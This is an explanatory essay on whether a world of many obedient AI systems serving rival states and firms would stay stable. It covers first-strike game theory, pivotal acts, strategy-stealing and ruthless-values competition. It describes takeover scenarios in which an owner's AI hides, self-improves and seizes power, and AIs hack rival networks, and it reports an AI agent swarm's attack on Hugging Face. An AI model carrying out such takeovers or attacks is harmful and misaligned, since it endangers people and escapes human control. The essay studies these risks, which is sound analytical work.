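# Would a world of many aligned AI systems serving rival firms and states be stable?

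## What the question asks and how AI power is spread today

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what people intend. Most writing on the dangers of advanced AI is about failures of alignment, in which a system pursues goals that nobody gave it. Less has been written about what would happen if alignment succeeded and several rival firms and states each owned powerful AI that faithfully served its owner. The owners would still want different things. They might settle into a lasting balance, as the nuclear powers have so far, or they might race, break their agreements and go to war.

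Alignment does not work reliably yet. OpenAI says a swarm of its AI agents likely carried out the July 2026 attack on the company Hugging Face. Assuming that alignment works is still useful, because it isolates a danger that better engineering would not remove. If AI systems all obey their owners, whatever goes wrong comes from what the owners want and fear, and from how they deal with one another.

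### Aligned with whom

An AI system's principal is the person, firm or state whose wishes it serves. An intent-aligned AI reliably tries to do what its principal wants, whatever that is. Under the usual definition, which the researcher Paul Christiano gave in 2018, alignment is a relation between one AI and one principal, so it doesn't cover relations between principals. If one state wants an island that another state holds, the first state's AI will try to take it and the second's will try to keep it. Making either AI more faithful would not settle who gets the island. It could make the conflict worse, because human officers and clerks sometimes refuse orders or delay carrying them out, and a perfectly intent-aligned AI would not.

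A value-aligned AI acts on good values of its own and may refuse its principal. The philosopher Iason Gabriel listed six things an AI might be aligned with. Five are the user's instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences and interests, and the sixth is what the AI morally ought to do. A value-aligned AI could decline to plan a surprise attack, and if the AI systems on both sides had similar values, they might find agreements that their principals had missed. But someone has to choose the values, and a government in a close contest has little reason to buy a weapon that may refuse orders.

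Today's systems are a mixture, since their makers train them to follow users within limits the makers set. Those limits are already in dispute. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Adam Segal describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Pentagon disagreed in late 2025 and early 2026 over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk while US forces were using Claude in operations in Iran.

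### One dominant AI or many

The contrast between one dominant AI and many goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Bostrom asked whether the first project to build it would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for the project to impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. A project that gained and used such a lead would create what he called a singleton, a world with a single decision-making agency at the top. That agency could be an AI, a dictator or a democratic world government.

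His answer depended largely on how quickly AI would improve. In recursive self-improvement, AI does the research that makes the next AI more capable, and the cycle repeats. If this takes a project from roughly human ability to superintelligence in days, a rival a few months behind never gets to compete. If it takes decades, several projects will probably get there side by side. AI Alignment Forum's *Multipolar Scenarios* page, which points to Bostrom's book, defines such a scenario as one in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. That would include some very unequal worlds. Here, for judging stability, a multipolar world means one in which several actors hold comparable power and none can dictate to the rest. Bostrom did not assume such a world would stay multipolar, and considered how a singleton might still form later, through a further jump in technology or by treaty.

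Some alignment researchers hoped that the first holder of powerful AI would use it for a pivotal act, a single action that stops anyone else from building dangerous AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term, uses the stock example of an AI that destroys all the world's graphics processors, the chips on which most AI runs, though he meant it as a stand-in rather than a plan. In a multipolar world, nobody has carried out a pivotal act, perhaps because nobody could or dared to. New AI builders can therefore keep appearing, and any safety has to come from defences, threats and agreements that keep working year after year.

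### An invented cast, and some terms

The later arguments use three invented actors, all of which have intent-aligned AI. A is a state with 60% of the world's AI capacity, meaning the computing power to train and run advanced systems. B is a state with 39%. It has stronger armed forces than A today, but its leaders know it is falling behind in AI. C has 1% and is reckless. It might be a small state, a company or one very rich person.

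Suppose B builds missile defences only to protect itself. A is now less confident that it could retaliate against an attack, so A arms too, and B feels less safe than when it started. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which steps one side takes for its own safety make the other side less safe. Now suppose A and B would both rather divide influence than fight, but B expects A to break the deal in five years, when A will be strong enough to do so. This is a commitment problem, in which a bargain both sides prefer to war fails because one side will later gain by breaking it.

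How much either of them has to fear depends partly on the offence-defence balance, which is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with defending against the attack. A and B can discourage C from attacking by making an attack likely to fail (deterrence by denial) or by threatening a damaging response (deterrence by punishment). Under a proposed standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would deter bids for dominance, such as one A might make, by threatening to sabotage them. Some optimism about B's position rests on strategy-stealing, the idea that any route to influence open to one AI is open to other AIs of similar means. If it holds, B can copy whatever A does and keep roughly its 39%.

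### Who the rivals are

In theory, rivalry between firms under one government is the mildest case. If one company's AI wrecked another company's data centre, prosecutors could charge the people responsible, and the state could fine the firm, break it up or seize its computers. These remedies work only if the government stays stronger than the firms and understands what they are building. Segal doubts that the United States has such a settled arrangement. He notes that the leading AI companies know their own systems better than regulators do, and he quotes OpenAI researchers who think it plausible that private spending on advanced AI now exceeds the military research budget of nearly every country. In China, he says, firms and the state do not always want the same thing, but the Communist Party is in command.

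Great powers have no court or police force above them to enforce a bargain, and several have nuclear weapons. A and B are in this position. American and Chinese AI companies are too, in practice, because their competition is tied to their governments' competition.

Thousands of companies, groups and individuals could also each hold strong AI. A threat of punishment only works if the victim can tell who attacked, and that gets harder as the number of suspects grows. With enough holders, some will be careless or malicious even if most are not. Evidence that two superpowers can deter each other is therefore weak evidence that the worst of these holders can be deterred.

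### How it could end

Such a world could settle into a lasting balance, in which several powers survive, none gains a decisive strategic advantage, and they avoid a major war. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an online essay, sets a usable standard for "lasting": the balance must hold at least until the end of this century. War between these powers could instead leave one victor or ruin them all. One power could also win by striking first, as in a scenario by the alignment researcher Seth Herd, or by secretly building a lead so large that the others give in. Finally, people could slowly lose control without any war, if competition pushes every firm and government to hand more decisions to machines to avoid falling behind.

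The rivals might also merge by agreement. In one of the essay's stories, the nuclear powers move all frontier AI development into a single inspected complex and build a superintelligence that serves all of their governments. In another, they deter each other with threats of sabotage until they can sign a treaty enforced by AI systems that have shown they comply with it. The essay classes both outcomes as multipolar because no nation comes to rule the others. But a single AI serving a committee of governments looks a lot like Bostrom's singleton. That story describes how rivals might stop having separate AI systems, so it doesn't show whether many separate systems would be stable.

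The essay also gives rough odds. The leading project has a two-thirds chance of trying for sole dominance, and a quarter of those attempts avoid catastrophe. It has a one-third chance of trying for a multipolar outcome, and three quarters of those attempts avoid catastrophe. Together these give about 17% for one winner, 25% for a multipolar world and 58% for catastrophe. These are one person's guesses, and they do not carry over to a world where alignment works, because the essay explains the 58% mainly as AI taking over while nations try to beat each other. But the essay also gives misuse as one reason a bid for sole power would probably go badly, and that reason still applies when alignment works, because an obedient AI does nothing to prevent misuse by its principal.

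### How evenly capability is spread now

The top-ranked AI model changes often. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from more than 50 tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In July 2026 it published how long each leading model had stayed first on the index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days, from March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. None of the 17 leaders since then, up to June 2026, lasted 100 days. OpenAI's o1 came closest with 98, and the median was about seven weeks.

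That overstates how often power changes hands. Epoch counted models rather than firms, and a firm's new model often replaces its own previous one in the lead. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 overtook it, so OpenAI led for 194 days straight. Epoch also counted any higher score as a change of leader, even when the difference was well within the margin of error. In the June data, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.29 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.00, with uncertainty ranges more than ten points wide, so the two were effectively tied. Finally, Epoch dated each lead from the model's release, so the count leaves out any lead a firm holds with an unreleased system. Hidden leads like these would matter most to a rival trying to judge its own safety.

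American models have stayed ahead of Chinese ones, but descriptions of the gap differ. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the gap between the best American and Chinese models as almost completely closed. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives Stanford's figure as 2.7%.

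The two findings conflict less than they seem to. According to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), the 2.7% figure comes from Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. In March 2026 the top American model had 1,503 points and the top Chinese one had 1,464. A percentage difference between such ratings means little, because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Under the usual Elo formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means winning about 56% of the votes. People asking everyday questions can barely tell the two models apart, which is compatible with a lag of several months on hard tests. Hard tests are the better guide for a contest over weapons, cyberattacks or AI research. Heffernan, a secondary source, also relays an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that the American lead is about six and a half months. The institute estimates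 that the lead would be nearer 13 months if Chinese developers did not train on the outputs of American models.

How soon someone like C could obtain strong AI depends largely on open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best of these had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, or eight points on the index, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. This may be an underestimate. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch's own June table also shows a longer lag. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese firm Z.ai released that month, scored slightly below what Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached seven months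 earlier. Either way, the delay is well under the 352 days for which GPT-4 led all other models. Even with the files, a holder with 1% of the world's chips can run far fewer copies than one with 60%.

Computing power is much less evenly spread than model quality. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page (October 2026 entry) puts 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Older accounts, including Segal's, give 75% and 15%. Those figures match *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covered only a dataset of large AI supercomputers, so the difference doesn't prove that China's share has fallen. The yearly shares of new supply are better evidence of a trend. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter relaying Epoch's data, puts the American share at 60 to 63% a year from 2022 to 2024, about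 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026.

Ownership is even more lopsided. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch's median estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100s were smuggled through 2025, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of all China's AI computing power. Chinese production is unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch expects the Chinese manufacturer Huawei to make less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips.

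Epoch AI found that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent theirs. Anthropic gets much of its supply from Google, which sells competing models, so some firms could cut off their rivals' computing power.

Segal calls the AI world "currently bipolar", with the United States and China dominant. That is fair judging by the quality of the best models. But China is much further behind in computing power, where the split looks more like one leader with a distant second. How much this difference matters depends on recursive self-improvement. If AI research stays slow and dependent on people, a rival seven months behind is still a serious rival. If AI systems take over that research, computing power will determine how much research each side can do, and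 Segal expects the gap between leaders and followers to widen, perhaps until the middle powers can never catch up.

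## The case that the first to attack wins

A world of many obedient AI systems might end when one owner orders a surprise attack. Seth Herd made this case in a short LessWrong post, *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), and asked readers to talk him out of it. He thinks people can solve alignment, at least in the sense of building AI that follows orders, but he wrote that he wasn't sure he wanted to keep helping with that until he understood what would happen next.

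### Herd's argument

Herd expects the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can, to be intent-aligned. He says the people who run AGI projects like power and prefer their own values to the average of humanity's. He also thinks an intent-aligned AI is easier to build than a value-aligned one, partly because its makers can correct mistakes as they go. Even if that technical argument is weak, he says, the people in charge can use it as an excuse to do what they wanted anyway.

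He then argues that whoever first has AGI probably won't perform a pivotal act. He assumes AI improves fairly slowly, so an early AGI couldn't do anything as clean as melting the world's AI chips. It would have to break into rival projects' software and then watch everyone to stop new projects. That could fail or provoke a nuclear war. The people in charge might also lack the nerve. A government would be more likely to try, but its attempt would also be more likely to end in nuclear war.

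As AGI spreads, more and more owners have systems that can improve themselves. Herd asks how long it will be before one of these owners tells an AI to hide, improve itself and take over. He imagines robots building factories in some remote place, and the factories producing more robots and computers. The hidden AI would use these to become more intelligent and develop new weapons, and it would attack once it had a good enough weapon. Better network security wouldn't help much, because the AI would be growing outside the networks the defenders were watching.

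The AI owner who attacks first probably wins. Herd thinks this would tend to be the worst owner, because selfish people hesitate less than decent people to risk mass destruction. He fears the result would be human extinction or a permanent dictatorship.

One commenter pointed out that an early AGI might need a huge cluster of commercial chips, or extremely precise factories, to improve itself, and that both are hard to hide. Herd replied that he meant AI that needs no people at all, so his scenario would have to wait until robots about as capable as humans are on sale. He expected that within ten years.

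### Does striking first pay?

Herd calls the situation a "non-iterated Prisoner's Dilemma" with a growing number of players. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but if both attack, both end up worse off than if neither had. "Non-iterated" means that the players meet only once, so nobody can punish an attack later.

Herd gives no payoffs, so the numbers here are invented to show what his claim requires. Suppose total victory is worth 4 to A or B, lasting peace 3, and defeat or ruin 0. Suppose also that a side attacking alone is certain to win, and that if both attack at once, each has a one in four chance of victory, for an expected payoff of 1. Each cell lists A's payoff first, then B's.

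| | B holds back | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A strikes | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by striking and 3 by holding back. If B strikes, A gets 1 by striking and 0 by holding back. So A should strike no matter what it expects B to do, and the same goes for B. They end up with 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Trust doesn't help, because A would do better by striking even if it were sure B would never attack.

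Now suppose that a lone attack works only half the time, and that a failed one starts a war that ruins both sides. Attacking alone is then worth half of 4, or 2.

| | B holds back | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A strikes | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Striking is no longer always the better choice. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, A can expect 3p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1, from striking. Holding back is better when p is above one half. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt. A and B can live in peace as long as each thinks the other is more likely than not to hold back. If both put that probability below one half, both attack, even though both know that peace would have been better.

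The prisoner's dilemma returns once a lone attack has more than a 75% chance of success, because attacking alone is then worth more than 3, the payoff from mutual peace. Even below that point, better odds for the attacker make peace more fragile. At a 70% chance of success, each side has to be more than 83% sure that the other will hold back before holding back is its own better choice.

The chance of success depends mostly on whether the victim can still hit back. One commenter asked Herd what makes the present world safe, given that nuclear and biological weapons already make attack easier than defence. Herd answered that AGI might allow a victory without mutually assured destruction, and that it might spread much further than those weapons have. The first point matters most for A and B. Nuclear weapons are very hard to defend against, but no nuclear power can count on destroying another's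 weapons before they are launched, so a lone attack isn't worthwhile. For Herd to be right about A and B, AI has to remove the victim's ability to retaliate, since making attacks easier would not be enough.

The case for attacking also depends on how much victory is worth compared with peace. Some of the takeover methods that Herd lists would wreck much of the Earth, and most rulers would prefer a share of a rich planet to a ruined one. Another commenter suggested that rivals could agree to divide the enormous wealth that AI would create. Herd liked this idea and said it would reduce the urge to strike first among a small number of owners. Such an agreement would raise the value of peace in the tables. If peace were worth 3.5, a lone attack would need more than a seven in eight chance of success to be worthwhile.

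These payoffs would differ between players. C is so small that it might gain very little from peace. If peace were worth 0.1 to C and victory 4, a 3% chance of victory would be enough to make an attack attractive. A and B could be playing the second game with each other while C plays something closer to the first.

The "non-iterated" part of Herd's claim also depends on how complete the victory is. If the victim survives an attack and can fight back for years, even the first table can support peace. Suppose that each side responds to an attack by attacking in every later round, and that after each round there is a chance d of another. Holding back earns 3 every round, or 3/(1 − d) in total on average. Attacking earns 4 once and 1 in every later round, or 4 + d/(1 − d) on average. Holding back is at least as good when d is one third or more. This calculation doesn't apply to Herd's attacker,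 because the attack leaves no rival able to play another round.

Some commenters hoped that good advice would keep the peace, since every owner would have a superhuman adviser that could warn of disaster. Herd agreed that owners would get such advice but doubted that cooperation would always be the better option. A good adviser could help A and B a great deal if they were in the situation shown in the second table but thought they were in the first. In the first table's situation, an honest adviser that cared only about A's interests would tell A to strike.

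### Intelligence, resources and secrecy

C can threaten A only if it can make up for having a sixtieth of A's capacity. A commenter raised this with Herd, arguing that rogue owners would have far fewer resources than everyone defending against them. Herd replied that anyone who can hide can build up resources exponentially. The commenter answered that the defenders can grow exponentially too, so the balance need not change.

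The commenter is right about the arithmetic. If C's capacity doubled every year and A's stood still, C would overtake A in about six years. If both doubled every year, C would still have a sixtieth of A's capacity a century later. C can catch up only by growing faster than A, which exponential growth alone doesn't ensure. Herd then put his case differently. He expects the worst owners to grow as fast as they can while better owners hold back, because decent people won't want to turn the Moon, let alone the Earth, into an arms factory. He also thinks physics favours attack, but he ended by saying the truth is unknown.

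A large enough advantage in intelligence might make up for C's lack of resources. Herd cites Eli Tyre as reaching a similar conclusion more systematically. Tyre distinguishes conflicts decided by intelligence, where a slightly smarter side can beat a much larger one, from those decided by resources, where the side with more machines reliably wins even against a smarter opponent.

Suppose, as a toy model, that a side's fighting strength is its resources multiplied by its intelligence raised to some power. If the power is 1, C's AI has to be 60 times as intelligent as A's to make up for C's smaller capacity. If the power is 10, it only has to be about one and a half times as intelligent. Nobody knows the right power for a war between advanced AI systems, or whether a single number could describe such a war.

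Who counts as a serious rival today also depends on whether intelligence or resources decide conflicts. If intelligence does, China is fairly close to the United States, and a small group with a stolen model might be dangerous. If resources do, the United States is far ahead and small groups hardly matter. Intelligence and resources are hard to separate, though, because an actor with more chips can also do more AI research.

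Tyre argues that the case for a pivotal act holds only if some way of fighting favours either the attacker or the more intelligent side, and an owner can develop and use it cheaply or quietly. Nuclear weapons favour the attacker, but making them takes scarce materials and a large industrial programme, which has helped governments limit the number of nuclear powers to nine. A weapon that a small group could make in secret would be much harder to control.

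Tyre expects such a weapon to turn up because the attacker chooses how to fight. If the defender would win nine kinds of conflict and lose the tenth, the attacker will choose the tenth. Otto Barten and Sammy Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, similarly argue that layers of imperfect defences fail if victory in one area is enough for a takeover. But victory in one area often isn't enough. Germany lost the First World War even though its submarines did terrible damage to Allied shipping.

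Victory over one rival may not last either. According to *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, states have struggled to keep new technology secret from each other. Even if a new weapon lets one state conquer another, the remaining states will notice and copy it. This weakens Herd's scenario if the attacker has to defeat its rivals one at a time, but not if it hides until it can defeat them all at once.

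### Why good AI might fail to stop bad AI

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Steven Byrnes (2022) argues that good AGIs would often fail to stop bad ones. This is an argument against the obvious reply to Herd, that the defenders would have powerful AI too. The bad AGIs Byrnes describes are out of control, with no principal directing them. Some of his reasons apply equally to AI that obeys a hostile owner, while others change in that case.

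His point that attacking can be easier than defending also applies to AIs that serve owners, with one adjustment. An AI with no principal could use weapons that make the planet unlivable for humans, but an owner who orders an attack has to survive it. This rules out the most extreme attacks for most owners, though it still leaves many that an owner could survive and a rival could not. Herd makes a related point when he compares his scenario with Byrnes's, which centres on AI setting off a full nuclear exchange. Herd thinks Byrnes's scenario is less likely because he expects the first groups with AGI to avoid apocalyptic attacks.

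Byrnes also argues that people won't trust good AGIs enough to let them defend effectively. If alignment works, an AI's owner can trust it, but the owner's rivals can't, because it will do whatever its owner wants. If the owner offered to patrol a rival's computer networks for hidden threats, the rival would be foolish to accept. This distrust between rivals may do as much harm as the distrust of one's own AI that alignment removes.

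Limited resources, another of Byrnes's reasons, would often be less of a problem for an attacker in a fight between rival owners. If A and B have 99% of the world's AI capacity between them, C starts far behind them when they cooperate. But if A and B fight each other, their combined capacity is not available for defence.

Byrnes thinks responsible people would be reluctant to use AGI aggressively. This applies fully here, and it is close to Herd's reason for thinking that the worst owner strikes first. Barten and Martin point out that a defender's AI also has to obey the law if its owner does, while an attacker's AI can break into computers, steal money and use it to hire people. They compare defensive AI to existing institutions. A private security firm has few legal powers outside its clients' own systems. A police force generally has to wait for a crime and can't act abroad. An army or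 secret service can reach further, but another country might treat what it does as an act of war. Staying within the law does give defenders some advantages, including public trust and help from the authorities.

An attacking AI is also harder to stop when its owner ordered the attack. That owner will protect the AI and deny that anything is wrong, whereas the owner of an AI that has escaped control usually wants it shut down and can give the defenders permission and technical help. Barten and Martin expect some owners of intent-aligned AI to order takeovers, perhaps because those owners believe they would run the world better.

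The remedy changes most when the threat is a rival state's AI instead of an out-of-control one. Byrnes concludes that the defenders may have to stop bad AGIs from existing in the first place, and one of the drastic options he considers is forcibly preventing anyone from creating AGI. This is an extreme safety measure against an out-of-control AI, but preventing a rival state's AI means attacking that state, which is the war the defenders were trying to avoid.

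### If the first attack wins, why was a pivotal act hard?

One commenter thought that Herd contradicts himself by saying both that a pivotal act would be difficult and that the first to attack probably wins. An attack that really wins is a pivotal act, because the winner can stop anyone else from building AI. If that is too difficult, an attacker who beats today's rivals can't stop new ones from building AI and displacing it, so the first attack doesn't win.

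Herd answered that an act can succeed and still be difficult, because it may be bloody and dangerous. People might therefore put it off until only a bloodier version is left. Worse still, the act might be carried out by the worst person instead of the best. By "pivotal act" he had meant a good one, but he agreed that the same capabilities could serve other purposes, and he feared that people would use them that way.

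That is a decent answer, but it changes the argument. Herd originally expected no pivotal act partly because early AGI would be too weak to carry one out cleanly. His answer makes the outcome depend on the owners' character. For AI to spread as he describes, every leading owner has to decline to attack, even as its AI grows powerful enough to succeed, until someone worse gets hold of a comparable system.

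History offers some evidence that a leading state may not stop its rivals. As another commenter noted, the United States did not stop the Soviet atomic project before the Soviets had a bomb, though doing so might have kept the world unipolar. Starting a war is a large step even for a government with a clear advantage. The same commenter thought that nobody should be more than about 80% confident that the US government would block every adversary's AI project before it reached the level needed for a takeover.

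Herd ended up expecting the opposite. Two days after posting, he added that the first groups to control AGI will probably attempt a pivotal act, even a risky one, before fully self-improving AI spreads. If that's right, the first attack would come earlier and from a different attacker, probably A, the leading state, acting before C has anything dangerous. At that point B would have stronger armed forces than A, and perhaps nuclear weapons.

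### How planning a pivotal act provokes rivals

B might not wait for A to act. Andrew Critch (2022), in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, argues that planning a pivotal act does harm even if no one carries it out. He was writing about AI companies that might use aligned AGI to shut down everyone else's projects by force. He said the leading companies did not seem to have this plan, but that he had met at least a dozen people who seriously recommended it.

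Critch expects such a plan to leak, for instance when staff move to other companies. Rivals would then learn that the company was willing to break into their property, and might fear for their own safety. They would also see a contest that only one company could win. Both would make them more desperate and more willing to take risks. The company's own staff would feel pressure to use a powerful system quickly, before competitors could shut them down or defend themselves.

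Critch's objection is strongest in the second table, where restraint could work, but only if A and B are each confident that the other will hold back. Suppose B is 70% sure that A will hold back, and then learns that A's generals have a plan to disable foreign AI projects. If B's confidence drops to 40%, striking becomes the better choice for B. If A realises this, it has a reason to strike as well. The plan could therefore start a war that neither state wanted. In the first table the plan changes nothing, since both sides would attack anyway.

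Critch wants humanity to have ways of destroying AI hardware in an emergency, but he doesn't want AI developers to plan to use them. Instead, long before it had AGI, a company could show its new capabilities to influential outsiders, who could help bring in regulation. His follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, builds on Yudkowsky's observation that anything powerful enough to stop all other AGI can't be harmless just by being weak. Critch sees this as a reason not to want any actor to try to stop all other AGI alone.

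One reader replied that people who favour pivotal acts have usually given up on persuading institutions such as the United Nations. Telling them that humanity should do the job doesn't help if they can't get humanity to do it. "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan," the reader wrote. This is a serious problem for A and B too, because there is nobody both would trust with the power to destroy their AI hardware.

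### How long a handful of states might last

After reading the replies, Herd conceded that the world might survive with a handful of superintelligent systems controlled by a few governments. He had already compared his scenario to the nuclear standoff, which the world has so far survived with nine participants. In *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, Herd (2025) adds that the United States and Russia cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear weapons despite their hostility. He thinks the United States and China would have much the same motives for limiting the spread of AGI, though the practical challenges differ.

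Herd did not think this balance could last indefinitely, unless the AI systems found ways of cooperating that no human has thought of. Small yearly risks add up. If there were a 1% chance each year that one of the governments attacked, the chance of getting from 2026 to 2100 without an attack would be about 48%. At 0.1% a year, it would be about 93%. Herd gives no yearly figure, so his view is compatible with a balance that lasts for decades or for centuries.

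Herd hopes the governments would use the time to end the competition by declaring a worldwide moratorium on building more AGI, enforcing it with the systems they already had, and sharing the benefits widely enough for other governments to go along with it. They would then use their obedient AI to work out how to build a value-aligned superintelligence, and put it in charge before someone ruthless took power.

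## The case that many aligned AIs keep each other in check

Herd's reckless owner wins by doing something that nobody else does in time. The main counterargument is that A's and B's AIs can do anything C's AI can do, with 99 times the resources. Paul Christiano made this argument in 2019 and called its premise the strategy-stealing assumption.

### Copying a rival's strategy

The name "strategy-stealing" comes from a game theory proof that the second player in noughts and crosses can't have a strategy that always wins. If there were one, the first player could mark any square, pretend to be going second, and follow that strategy, since an extra mark never hurts the player who made it. Both players would then win, which is impossible.

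In a looser version of the argument, Christiano imagined people with aligned AI holding 99% of the world's resources and a hostile AI holding 1%. The hostile AI knows exactly what it wants, while people are still deciding. But almost any long-term goal first requires the same things, such as computers, energy, land and money, which Christiano calls flexible influence. If the hostile AI finds a good way to get flexible influence, people can copy its method and decide later how to use what they gain.

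He drew on work by Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, about how much a coalition can secure for itself. In a simple version of the reasoning, 100 players with equal resources and the same finite list of options divide a prize of fixed size. Because their positions are identical, the game has an equilibrium in which all 100 play the same strategy, perhaps a randomised one, and each expects 1% of the prize. In an equilibrium, no player gains by switching alone. So if 99 players stick to that strategy, the hundredth can't expect more than 1% whatever it tries, even if the 99 don't know its plans.

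If C is the hundredth player and A and B own the other 99, C's share stays at about 1% as long as A and B use their AI as well as C uses its own.

Strategy-stealing protects B much less. The reasoning covers one small player who deviates alone, whereas A controls 60 of the 100 players and can move them together. If the rules let any majority divide the prize, A can take all of it, however clever B's AI is. B can't copy a strategy that needs 60% of the world's capacity. Taylor's theorems are also narrow. One applies only to a very particular kind of game, and the other needs a coalition of a certain size that knows the other players' strategies in advance. Strategy-stealing is therefore a fairly good argument that C won't outgrow everyone else, but a weak one that A won't take over B, whose best protection is still its armed forces.

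### Keeping a share of a smaller world

The prize in Taylor's game has a fixed size, but war destroys resources. Suppose A, B and C have resources worth 60, 39 and 1, and a war destroys nine tenths of what each owns, leaving them with 6, 3.9 and 0.1. Strategy-stealing has worked perfectly, because all three have kept their shares of the total, even though the world is 90% poorer.

Destruction can also change the shares. Suppose C hides its people and machines underground and then starts a war that destroys 95% of what A and B own but only half of what C owns. C ends up poorer, but its share rises from 1% to about 9%. A selfish owner who wanted to live well wouldn't do this, but one who cared about rank, or who hoped to build on the larger share afterwards, might.

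In a 2025 talk on whether good values can survive competition, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes wasteful conflict from failures of strategy-stealing, in which one side has an advantage that the other can't copy. In an arms race, both sides would rather have smaller arsenals and spend the savings on something else, so there is a deal that everyone would prefer. He is optimistic that better technology will help people reach such deals. But when strategy-stealing fails, the side with the advantage may not want to give it up.

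### Where copying breaks down

Christiano listed eleven ways his assumption could fail. The most obvious is that alignment is hard, so a hostile AI can reason well about how to achieve its own goals while nobody can get an AI to reason equally well about how to achieve people's goals. Solving alignment removes that problem, but several of the others still apply to rival owners of aligned AIs.

People are fragile, so a hostile AI could harm them by causing pandemics or food shortages, and they couldn't reply in kind because machines don't eat or fall ill. The imbalance is smaller when the enemy is a human owner, who is also vulnerable to hunger and disease. But one side, C, may have a few hundred people to protect while its rival, A, has hundreds of millions, so C can threaten A's cities in a way that A can't match. C could demand payment for not attacking, and A couldn't use the same threat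 to get the money back.

Large groups also have trouble acting together. C may be one person with one plan, while A and B distrust each other and each has laws, customs and quarrelling officials. Their AI systems might identify C's strategy and recommend an excellent response that neither government manages to carry out.

C might also be more patient, reinvesting nearly everything while A and B spend much of their income on their citizens. If C grew by 30% a year and the others by 20%, C would catch up with their combined resources in about 57 years. Christiano responds by counting only the resources of people who care about the long term, since they would save at the same rate as C. If those people owned a third of what A and B have, the contest for the distant future would start at 33 to 1 instead of 99 to 1, and C would end up with about 3%. He regards this as a one-time advantage for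 the patient side. A critic found that too glib, because people might wish, on reflection, that they had cared more about the future before they lost so much of it.

The same critic saw a conflict between obedience and competitiveness. An AI that defers to its owner's mistakes will do worse than one that overrules them, and owners can't copy a strategy too subtle for them to recognise. Christiano replied that he had in mind something more like an instruction to make money and keep the owner in control of it, with the AI working out how, rather than an order as narrow as "start a car company". That helps an owner who is willing to delegate, but a government that insists on understanding every step would still fall behind one that doesn't.

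Finally, some people won't use AI well. They may refuse to use it, or hand their resources to a system that serves somebody else.

If three of the failures on Christiano's list each doubled C's share, C would go from 1% to 8%, still far from ruling the world. So one reader went too far, in C's case, in concluding from the list that the assumption is more or less false and not worth anyone's time. The fragility problem is different, because an owner who can kill most of a rival's population doesn't need to outgrow the rival first.

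### Whether ruthless owners compete better

Carlsmith worries mainly about what the AIs' owners want. He assumes that alignment works and AI does nearly all the labour, then asks whether some owners would win simply because their goals are better suited to winning.

His extreme example is a "locust-like" value system, whose holder wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. In a race to settle other galaxies, a locust will burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. A rival that wants to use the galaxies for something, even just making paperclips, can't copy this without destroying what it came for. It also can't make a deal with the locust to stop the burning, as it could with another paperclip maker, because the locust doesn't see the burning as a loss.

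Carlsmith also gives more familiar examples. An owner who refuses to lie or steal may lose to one who does both. The most effective strategy may involve suffering or tyranny that a decent owner won't accept. Some values may be easier to spread by persuasion than others, and people who don't stop to reflect may move faster than those who do. He answers the objection that liberal democracies have done well so far by pointing out that a hundred years of history covers only a small sample of the possible political strategies.

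A commenter on the talk thought locusts were less dangerous than Carlsmith suggested. The commenter put the chance that defence has the advantage in space at perhaps 80%, in which case owners could keep the regions they had settled. On that estimate, leaving locusts alone would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. Carlsmith had already expressed surprise in the talk at how confident people are about space warfare. The commenter also warned that a tiny owner might be able to destroy everything, for example by setting off vacuum decay, unless somebody policed all of space.

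An audience member suggested tolerating every value system except the locusts'. Carlsmith said this would help if other ways for ruthless actors to win turned out to be rare. He thinks the best futures would require restraining competition a good deal, at least from locusts, but the power to stop people from creating or holding certain values could itself become a tyranny. Such restraint would also be hard to achieve in a multipolar world, where A and B would have to agree on whom to restrain and neither could make the other comply.

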